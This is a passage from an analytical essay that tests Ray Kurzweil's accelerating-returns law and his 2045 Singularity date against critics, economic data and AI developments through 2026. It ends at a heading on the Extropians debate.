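4. When one paradigm nears its limit, people turn to another. The S-curves join up into exponential growth that continues after each of them has flattened.
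5. As a technology becomes more useful for its price, people spend more on improving it. The growth rate then rises as well.

He gave a small mathematical model of the first and last steps. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model has two assumptions:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge grow at a speed proportional to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and multiplies the second equation, the result is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed for information technology. (The formula he printed at the end of his derivation contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly than the double exponential that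 his equations imply.)

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, the same feedback would make it grow linearly. If it rose with the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth lies between these two cases. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But the model doesn't test this assumption, and it leaves out the possibility that later ideas are harder to find.

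### Forty-nine machines on a chart

His evidence for computing was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. The chart covers five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators that processed the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Makers of vacuum tubes, for example, kept shrinking them until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum, and transistors then replaced them.

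Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Critics compared technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that every paradigm has such a limit, but he thought that a series of paradigms does not, at least in this century.

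The vertical axis of the chart is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The machines instead formed a line that curved upwards. Kurzweil reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. He fitted a formula to the curve:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

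The table works out what it gives for several years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The last two rows are close to the points when he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain and then of all human brains.

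In the 2024 book, Kurzweil described a similar chart, covering 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line rather than an upward curve, and gave a doubling time of about sixteen months. He also wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had when the 2005 book came out. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, which agrees with sixteen months. His introduction stated the law more simply too, explaining why each advance makes the next one easier without claiming that the growth rate keeps rising. He still gave 2045 as the date.

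Kurzweil claims to predict the overall trend in technology, not which company or design will succeed. In the 2005 interview he compared technology to a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The comparison shows how many unpredictable projects could produce a smooth trend. It gives less reason to expect the trend to last, because the gas laws rest on well-tested physics, while his law rests mainly on the trends it is supposed to explain.

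### Six epochs, with the merger as the fifth

Kurzweil places computing in a six-epoch history of the universe. Each epoch uses the previous epoch's way of handling information to create a new way.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of connections between neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
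| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

In Kurzweil's account, DNA guided the growth of animals with brains, and one species that had both abstract thought and a useful thumb made technology. Once technology can reproduce the brain's methods, it can merge with the brain. In 2024 he placed humanity in the fourth epoch and expected a machine that passed the Turing test to bring us into the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads beyond Earth and reorganises ordinary matter so that it computes as efficiently as physics allows.

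To show that the epochs form one accelerating process, *The Six Epochs* includes a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. Its two logarithmic axes show how long ago each event happened and how long the next one took to follow. The points lie close to a straight line. To answer the suspicion that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found a similar line. Fifteen lists are stronger evidence than one, but their compilers lived at about the same time and may all remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones.

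On this chart, life begins roughly four billion years ago, and Kurzweil puts the next milestone, complex cells, two billion years later. The personal computer appeared a little under thirty years before his book, and the web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the gap is about half the time that remained until the book. A series in which every gap is half of what remains is hyperbolic, like the doublings that take 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, and add up to ten. Taken literally, the line on the chart would put infinitely many milestones before about 2005, when Kurzweil drew it. It therefore cannot support a date of 2045, and Kurzweil does not use it to calculate one.

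### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

In his best-known figure, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", meaning the rate in 2000. The figure follows from one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The world would make two years of progress per year by 2010, four by 2020, and 1,024 by 2100.

To reach 20,000 years, he has to count every decade at its final rate. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But the rate is below its final value for nearly all of each decade. If it rises smoothly, the total is 10 ÷ ln 2 × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

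| How to count each decade | 20th century | 21st century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its opening rate | 10 years | 10,230 years | 1,024 |
| Continuously | 14 years | 14,800 years | 1,024 |
| At its closing rate | 20 years | 20,460 years | 1,024 |

His statement that the twentieth century's progress equaled about twenty years at the rate of 2000 also matches the closing rate. So does his promise of a century of progress in 25 years, since 20 + 40 + 40 makes 100. With continuous counting, it would take about 30 years. The choice of method does not matter much to his case, because the ratio between the two centuries is ten doublings in every row, as he assumed at the start.

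A year of progress is much harder to define. Kurzweil measures it by how quickly people replace one basic technical approach with another, and there is no agreed way to count such replacements. The 20,000-year figure therefore illustrates what his assumption implies but is not further evidence for it.

### How he arrives at 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil expected the Singularity shortly before the middle of the century. In 2005 he set an exact year by comparing the computing power that people would buy with the power of human brains.

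Kurzweil had estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, and noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He rounded the human population up to ten billion, which put the total for all human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second.

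AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the rest from the book. With the multiplication written out, it goes as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
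3. Each year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶.
5. A trillion dollars will then buy 10³⁵, which is a billion times the power of all human brains.

The billion in the last step is a trillion divided by a thousand. Kurzweil chose that level as the Singularity, although none of the curves in his argument changes course in 2045. He considered the early 2030s, when a year's new computers would first match humanity, but decided that this would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the later level would transform the world when the earlier one would not, and suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened.

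Even a large change in the threshold moves the date by only a few years. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in fifteen years takes 30 doublings, or one every six months. At that rate, a threshold of a million times human intelligence would move the date five years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion times would move it five years later. Kurzweil made a similar point about the brain in 2001, when he calculated that if he had underestimated its power by a factor of a thousand, computers would match it only about nine years later than he expected.

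The speed of growth matters far more. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that computing power for a given price was doubling about once a year. At that constant rate, 30 doublings from the early 2030s would end in the early 2060s. At the rate he gave in 2024, one doubling every sixteen months, they would end in the early 2070s. He also wrote in 2005 that by 2030 $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Even from that higher starting level, the doublings would have to come about every eight months to finish by 2045. That requires the growth rate itself to increase, a part of the law that his 2024 introduction leaves out.

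Kurzweil agreed that a computer as powerful as a brain would not be intelligent without the right software, and in 2001 he thought the most promising way to get it was to copy the brain's methods. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, a researcher who had used studies of the auditory system to write a program that could locate and identify sounds. In 2005 he wrote that scientists had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, he expected effective models of all the regions by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that this progress shows software is improving quickly in some sense, but not that it will be ready when the hardware is.

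### How the merger would work

Kurzweil preferred nanobots to surgical implants. Surgeons can put an implant in only one or a few places in the brain, and he thought such a "thin pipe" would carry too little information. Billions of nanobots could work in billions of places, and patients would inject or even swallow them instead of having surgery. He considered the procedure easy to reverse because the nanobots could leave on command.

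Each nanobot would detect when nearby neurons fire, and could make them fire or stop them from firing. Kurzweil cited a device from the Max Planck Institute that did this without touching the neuron. Scientists had used it to control the movements of a living leech from a computer. The nanobots would also communicate with one another by radio. Two unconnected neurons could then affect each other through a pair of nanobots, so the network could add new connections to the brain, block old ones, and attach entirely nonbiological circuits. He expected this to expand human memory a trillionfold.

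The same robots could produce virtual reality by replacing the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin. In 2001 Kurzweil believed that the only obstacles were the size and cost of nanobots, and that they would be small and cheap enough by about 2030. The leech experiment supports only the claim that electronics can exchange signals with a few neurons. It does not show how billions of robots could power themselves, avoid blocking the capillaries, or find the right cells.

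In the 2024 version, more of the machinery is outside the body. Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to remote computers in the cloud. Virtual neurons there would add layers to the neocortex, allowing people to form more abstract ideas than the brain can by itself. They would also be faster, since he estimates that biological neurons run at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion.

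If the machine part of a person's thinking equaled the biological part in some year and then doubled annually, it would be 1,024 times as large after a decade, and neurons would do less than a thousandth of the processing. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the machine part to predominate during the 2030s. In 2024 he wrote that the machine part would provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological part by the time people connected to the cloud.

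Kurzweil also uses the machine part to answer the objection that, if progress keeps accelerating, people will eventually be unable to think fast enough to produce it. *The Six Epochs* replies that scientists will by then be mostly nonbiological. Scientists who think a million times faster than we do would finish a century of work in about an hour. But computers that shared nothing with any human brain would sustain the acceleration just as well, so the law of accelerating returns is not by itself a reason to expect people to be part of what it produces.

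### From a billion times to many millions

The size of the promised gain has also changed. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005. IEET's summary of his views, *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), says the intelligence of the whole human-machine civilisation will grow a billionfold by 2045. In a statement quoted in Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he said instead that humans would multiply their own "effective intelligence" a billion times by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, he predicts that we will extend our minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

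The 2024 figure describes how much a merged mind gains over its biology, so it cannot replace the 2005 figure. If ten billion people each had a millionfold extension, together they would have 10³² calculations per second. In 2005, Kurzweil had expected the world to add a thousand times that much in 2045 alone.

The smaller predicted increase is consistent with the slower growth. Going from thousands of times a brain's capacity to millions takes about ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each, roughly the time between the early 2030s and 2045. Kurzweil does not present this calculation. He refers readers to the long-term trends in the 2005 book for the date and writes that "we have kept on schedule".

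### Why he thinks the result is still human

A person whose thinking is more than 99.9 percent machine might seem to have been replaced, not extended. Kurzweil argues separately about whether such a person would be the same individual. He addresses whether the person would be human in the 2005 chapter by appealing to human origins and our habit of exceeding our limits, and he adds to this argument in other writings.

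Kurzweil argues that our civilisation already combines humans and machines, so the merger would continue something old. He thinks people expect to lose something by merging because they picture the machines they know, which lack the subtlety of living things. He expects later machines to surpass humans in the qualities that critics want to protect, including emotional understanding.

He also argued in 2001 that the merger is one of "method and organization" as well as of materials. Engineers would learn how the brain works and build machines that work the same way. This is his strongest reason, because it gives the machine part something in common with human thought beyond having human makers. A pocket calculator also has human makers, but nobody calls it human. The argument depends, however, on how brain-like the machines turn out to be. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that deep learning, the technique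 behind current AI, is recreating the powers of the neocortex. But a machine could match those powers without sharing the neocortex's methods, and this reason would then lose much of its force.

Kurzweil was less reassuring about people who decline to merge. In his timeline of 2000, they cannot meaningfully take part in conversations with people who have implants. In the Edge talk he predicted that machines would look to them like "transcendent servants" that meet all their needs with a tiny fraction of their intelligence. The 2005 chapter ends with an imagined conversation between Kurzweil and a woman named Molly, who concludes that she will be a "revered pet". He assures her that keeping biological people will take almost none of the machines' resources, since all life on Earth makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares this to the way people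 now try to preserve the rain forest, and Molly replies that she thinks a little of it is still left.

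## The forecast tested against events, 2005 to 2026

Kurzweil has kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity since 2005, so two decades of events now provide evidence about his forecast and those of several critics.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, collected much of the milestone data in Kurzweil's 2005 book and has argued with him about it ever since. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the dispute is almost entirely about whether human progress is exponential or only looks that way because we are halfway up an S-shaped curve.

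Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the simplest S-curve, the logistic function. A quantity grows logistically when its speed depends both on how much growth has happened and on how much is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly while there are few of them, then quickly, then slowly again as the grass runs out. In symbols:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when growth is half complete, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential. Even when the curve has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher, so early data provide very little information about the ceiling.

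Modis argues that a growth process seriously affects society only after completing about a tenth of its growth. If computers are already transforming society, as Kurzweil believes, by his reasoning they can improve by at most another factor of 14. But computers had changed banks and offices by the 1980s, and their price-performance has since risen far more than 14-fold.

Modis's own forecasts were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. His latest data point was an Intel chip with about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, followed by a lull. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's people were online,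 according to the International Telecommunication Union.

Kurzweil's reply appears in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He complains that Modis presents S-curves as an objection. Kurzweil had already accepted in his 2005 book that each technology follows one, and argued that another then takes over. He also rejects most of Modis's examples, because car accidents, AIDS cases and national income are not information technologies. He thinks the right measure is calculations per second per constant dollar. Modis answers that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Kurzweil accepts that this will happen eventually, but expects it long after the Singularity.

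The measure Kurzweil chose has followed neither man's prediction. In his 2012 reply he wrote that its growth was speeding up. But in his 2001 essay he wrote that the doubling time had fallen to a year, and in his 2024 book he gives sixteen months. The two charts use different selections of machines, so the comparison is rough. Growth seems to have slowed somewhat, when he expected it to speed up, but it has not levelled off.

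Vernor Vinge, commenting on Modis in the same volume, asked the more useful question of how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. An S-curve rules out a Singularity only if it flattens below that level, and Modis's argument about curves does not establish what the level is.

### Milestones and memory

Modis also used the milestones to forecast. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the waiting time, so a milestone followed by another after 50 years brings twice as much change as one followed after 100. He fitted two curves to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and each curve gave dates for the next five.

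| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The second curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Like the line on Kurzweil's own chart, it therefore puts infinitely many milestones before a fixed date, which for this curve is about 2023. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) observed that none of the five milestones had appeared and took this as evidence against the Singularity.

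It is evidence against a forecast that Kurzweil had already disowned. After the writer Kevin Kelly cited a similar extension of the milestone chart, Kurzweil (2006) called it "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, because a straight line cannot be extended when the time axis is logarithmic. He wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that change has accelerated.

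In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as his next milestone, comparable to the internet or the printing press. It came ten years earlier than his logistic forecast. He now expects another milestone in about 2050 to 2052 and longer waits after that. His data do not yet show this slowdown. By his dates, the wait was 50 years from modern physics to the transistor and DNA, 45 years from those to the internet, and 28 years from the internet to AI.

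The apparent acceleration may also come from the choice of events on the lists. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues that Kurzweil mistook a logarithmic view of history for an exponential trend. Becker borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman in which players name a real person from each century, working backwards. Most people manage several centuries easily and then slow down because they know less about the distant past, not because less happened then. Becker also lists events missing from Kurzweil's chart, including gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. Someone making such a list in 1800 would presumably have found events crowded together just before that date.

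Kurzweil's defence was that fifteen separate lists show the same pattern. Modis, who assembled them, writes that only twelve were independent. One had no dates until he supplied them, another consisted of his own guesses, and one of the others was a biology professor's homework assignment. Modis himself raised the memory objection in 2012, saying he was playing devil's advocate.

Modis later answered that people do not forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This reduces the concern about omissions, but someone still has to judge which events are the most important, and six points are a weak basis for choosing between two curves. The objection does not apply to measured trends such as price-performance, which do not depend on memory. Kurzweil's case for 2045 relies on those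 trends and does not require the milestones.

### The effort behind each doubling

Kurzweil attributes the measured trends to feedback, in which better tools make the next improvement easier. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing the growth in chip density with the research effort behind it, measured in researchers. Becker reports that transistors per chip rose about two millionfold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning.

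In Kurzweil's simple model, computing power alone drives the growth of knowledge, and it can keep doubling at a steady rate without extra people. But engineers in 2014 needed 18 times as much effort as those in 1971 to improve chips at the same percentage rate, even though they had vastly better computers. This suggests that better tools helped but each doubling became harder, and employers hired more people to make up the difference. Kurzweil does allow for rising investment as a further source of growth, but in Bloom's data the increase only kept the rate of improvement from falling.

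Research effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, doubling about once a decade, while transistor counts doubled about five times as often. The finding implies that exponential growth will continue only while research effort keeps growing, which does not mean that progress will end soon. But the supply of human researchers is limited. Machines that could do the research would raise that limit, so it matters a good deal whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

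Hardware has physical limits as well. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told Becker that the cost of a transistor has risen in the most recent generations of chips. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, which leaves little room to shrink transistors further. Manufacturers can stack transistors in layers, as Kurzweil predicted, but Liu does not expect the number in a given volume to keep growing exponentially.

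In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for acceleration in the whole economy. The outcome of his growth model depends on how easily information can replace other things that people use and buy. If it replaces them poorly, slow-moving activities hold growth back even as computing becomes cheap and plentiful. If it replaces them well, the fast-improving part of the economy takes over and growth keeps rising.

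Early signs of the second outcome would be faster productivity growth and a rise in both capital's share of income and the share of capital devoted to information. Nordhaus looked for these signs in US statistics, and most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that any takeoff would be many decades away. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

His data come from before the present generation of AI, so they cannot rule out a change since then. Kurzweil could also repeat that national income is not an information technology. But he promises cures, material abundance and 20,000 years of progress in a century. Even if his chart of computing proves right, those promises will fail if the rest of the economy does not also improve exponentially.

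### Understanding the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as faster hardware, an argument set out in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without understanding it, or build an equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science. They expected progress to slow instead, an effect they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

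In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had in mind his argument about the genome, which he had explained to Kelly. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and shrinks to between 30 and 100 million bytes once repetitions are removed, so the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

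This limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can be very hard to understand. A few lines of code can produce patterns that nobody can predict without running the program. The genome also works only inside a cell that can already read it, and a brain keeps learning for years after it forms. So the genome argument makes it plausible that a manageable description of the brain exists, but doesn't show that scientists will find or understand it by any particular date.

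Progress in AI then made much of this dispute irrelevant. Kurzweil describes in his 2024 book how earlier researchers wrote expert knowledge as explicit rules in programs such as the 1970s medical system MYCIN. They ran into a "complexity ceiling" because rules interact, so correcting one mistake tended to create others. Ten rules can be combined in 1,023 ways. Modern systems instead learn from enormous amounts of data, using artificial neural networks that borrow some general ideas from the brain. Kurzweil's main reason in 2005 for expecting the software to be ready on time was that researchers would model the brain's several hundred regions one by one, but modern systems did not require this.

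Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong if they thought that difficulties in neuroscience would hold AI back until after 2045. Kurzweil was closer on timing, though not for the reason he had emphasised. A company can train a language model without knowing how neurons store a memory, but the complexity brake still matters for the merger, because anyone who wants to add artificial layers to a living neocortex has to know what signals to send it.

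### Recalculating 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 derivation requires price-performance to double 30 times between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, or about once every six months. At the sixteen-month doubling time he reported in 2024, 30 doublings would take forty years.

The starting point is also lower than forecast. The Letters from Prometheus blog post *Halfway to the Singularity* compares the forecast with the data in Kurzweil's 2024 book. By 2023, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but it bought about 10¹⁴, a hundredth of that. If that amount doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ in about 2036 and 10²⁶ in about 2076.

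In 2045, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. That is also the upper limit of the blog's estimates, which put 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as much more likely. At 10¹⁹, a trillion dollars would buy 10²⁸ calculations per second, a hundred times the power of all human brains by Kurzweil's estimate. He had forecast a billion times their power, so the result would fall short by a factor of ten million.

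Kurzweil could reply that people will spend more than a trillion dollars a year. Spending ten trillion would require 3.3 fewer doublings and bring the date forward by a little over four years. Even spending a hundred trillion, close to the value of everything the world now produces in a year, would bring it forward by only about nine years.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months since 2012. If halving the requirement counts as doubling the computer, the two rates can be added. Hardware contributes 1/16 of a doubling per month and algorithms 1/8, for a total of 3/16, or one doubling every 5.3 months. This is slightly faster than the 2005 derivation requires.

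The table starts from 10¹⁴ in 2023 and gives the year in which annual purchases of computing would reach Kurzweil's threshold.

| Spending per year | Hardware alone | Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | Algorithms halve it every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2076 | 2050 | 2041 |
| $10 trillion | 2072 | 2047 | 2039 |
| $100 trillion | 2067 | 2045 | 2038 |

So spending closes only a small part of the gap, while algorithms could close all of it if they kept improving at the recent rate for about two decades. That is a large improvement to expect. Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. To make up a factor of ten million through software alone, a program would have to do the same work with 10⁹ calculations per second, roughly what $1,000 could buy shortly before 2000 according to his 2001 formula. Nobody has proved this impossible,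 and the brain may be inefficient. But the measured gains come from one kind of program over about a decade, and early versions of a technology are often easier to improve than later ones.

The calculation also shows that the meaning of the forecast has shifted. Kurzweil derived 2045 from hardware progress, which by his own figures is now decades behind schedule. To keep the date, he has to rely on progress in software, for which the 2005 derivation gives no numbers.

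### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy as a reason to trust his next prediction. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) repeats his claim that 86 percent of 147 predictions were correct. The figure comes from his own 2010 review of the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86 percent counts the first two groups, 127 predictions in total.

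Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the same predictions into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) and had volunteers rate them on a five-step scale from true to false. The ratings were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought quite good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

He repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. These predictions were much less accurate. The volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false and only about a quarter true or mostly true.

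| Assessment | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147, about 2009 | 86 percent entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172, about 2009 | About as many right as wrong |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105, about 2019 | More than half plainly false |

The first two rows cover the same predictions, though Kurzweil and Armstrong divided them up differently. People who grade their own predictions can interpret them generously, and Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category included predictions that came true late. The volunteers had less reason to be generous, but they were self-selected, and many of the predictions were vague enough for two fair readers to disagree.

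The forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached, which makes a date forty years after the 2005 book less credible. Accuracy also varied by subject. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat people at chess by 2000, and one beat the world champion in 1997. Becker credits him with that success and with foreseeing the military use of drones. He has done worse on the human body, claiming in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty.

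Kurzweil's best long-range forecast may be the one for human-level AI, which he has predicted for 2029 since 1999. He points to a 2018 survey in which experts' combined forecast was about 2060, and to the forecasting site Metaculus, whose consensus reached 2029 in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026. He deserves some credit for keeping to his prediction for two decades, when few others shared it, before many forecasters moved toward it, though they could be wrong too.

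### Where machines stand in December 2026

Kurzweil made the Turing test his measure of human-level AI, and programs can now pass some versions of it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange text messages for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular human character, judges chose it 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they chose it 36 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

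The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has a $20,000 bet with Kurzweil that no machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, under much stricter rules than those of the 2025 experiment. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to do at least as well as two of the three people. A program that can pass as human for five minutes may well fail to do so for two hours, so the 2025 experiment does not settle the bet.

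Even a win for Kurzweil would now reveal less about intelligence than he once hoped. He writes that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities, since one that instantly solved any mathematical problem would give itself away. This is most obvious in mathematics. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how agents checked the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days.

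By the standards of 2005 this is extraordinary, and it is strong evidence against the view that machines would never do original intellectual work. It is not yet superintelligence, which would mean far exceeding the best humans at practically everything. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a system can make many attempts and have each one reliably checked. Few decisions in business or politics can be checked this way. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that a solution is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

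The hardware behind these systems fits Vinge's expectation better than Kurzweil's. In the 1993 essay, also known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge guessed that the software would take many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. Kurzweil cites a Google cloud system that by 2023 performed 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which by his own estimate equals the computing power of 2,600 brains.

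### Whether AI has begun to speed up AI

The runaway that Good and Vinge described requires machines to improve machines. Bloom's results make the question of whether they can do so urgent for Kurzweil too. AI companies have published mixed evidence on it.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That share does not measure how much faster the work went. Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, and people took as long as before over the remaining 74 percent, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

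METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a sharper change in OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. This is the clearest sign so far that the growth rate itself is rising, but it comes from one company and one kind of text. The faster fall also does not show what caused it, since better ideas from human researchers would produce the same curve as ideas from machines.

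Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

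These reports can all be accurate, because the companies measured different things and writing code is only one part of research. Progress may still have to wait for experiments to run or for people to decide what to try. But a strong runaway should be visible at DeepMind as well as at its rivals, and in October it was not. The evidence suggests that AI is making a real contribution to its own development, and that this contribution is growing quickly at some companies, but it doesn't yet show that each generation arrives sooner because the last one built it.

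Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, which is four years away. That date looks far less rash now than when he set it, and AI systems in 2026 already outperform every human at some of what he had in mind. For his Singularity to arrive on time, machines would have to take over the direction of research as well as much of the labour. Even then, Kurzweil's Singularity would require connecting the machines to human brains, and present implants mainly restore functions that patients have lost.

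## The rival meanings of the word, 1998 to 2026

The Singularity has not begun by Kurzweil's present definition, because nobody's brain works as one mind with a machine. The heads of several AI companies announced in 2026 that it had begun or was close, but they were mostly using the word in other senses. People who expect a Singularity had been arguing about those senses since the 1990s.

### The Extropians debate

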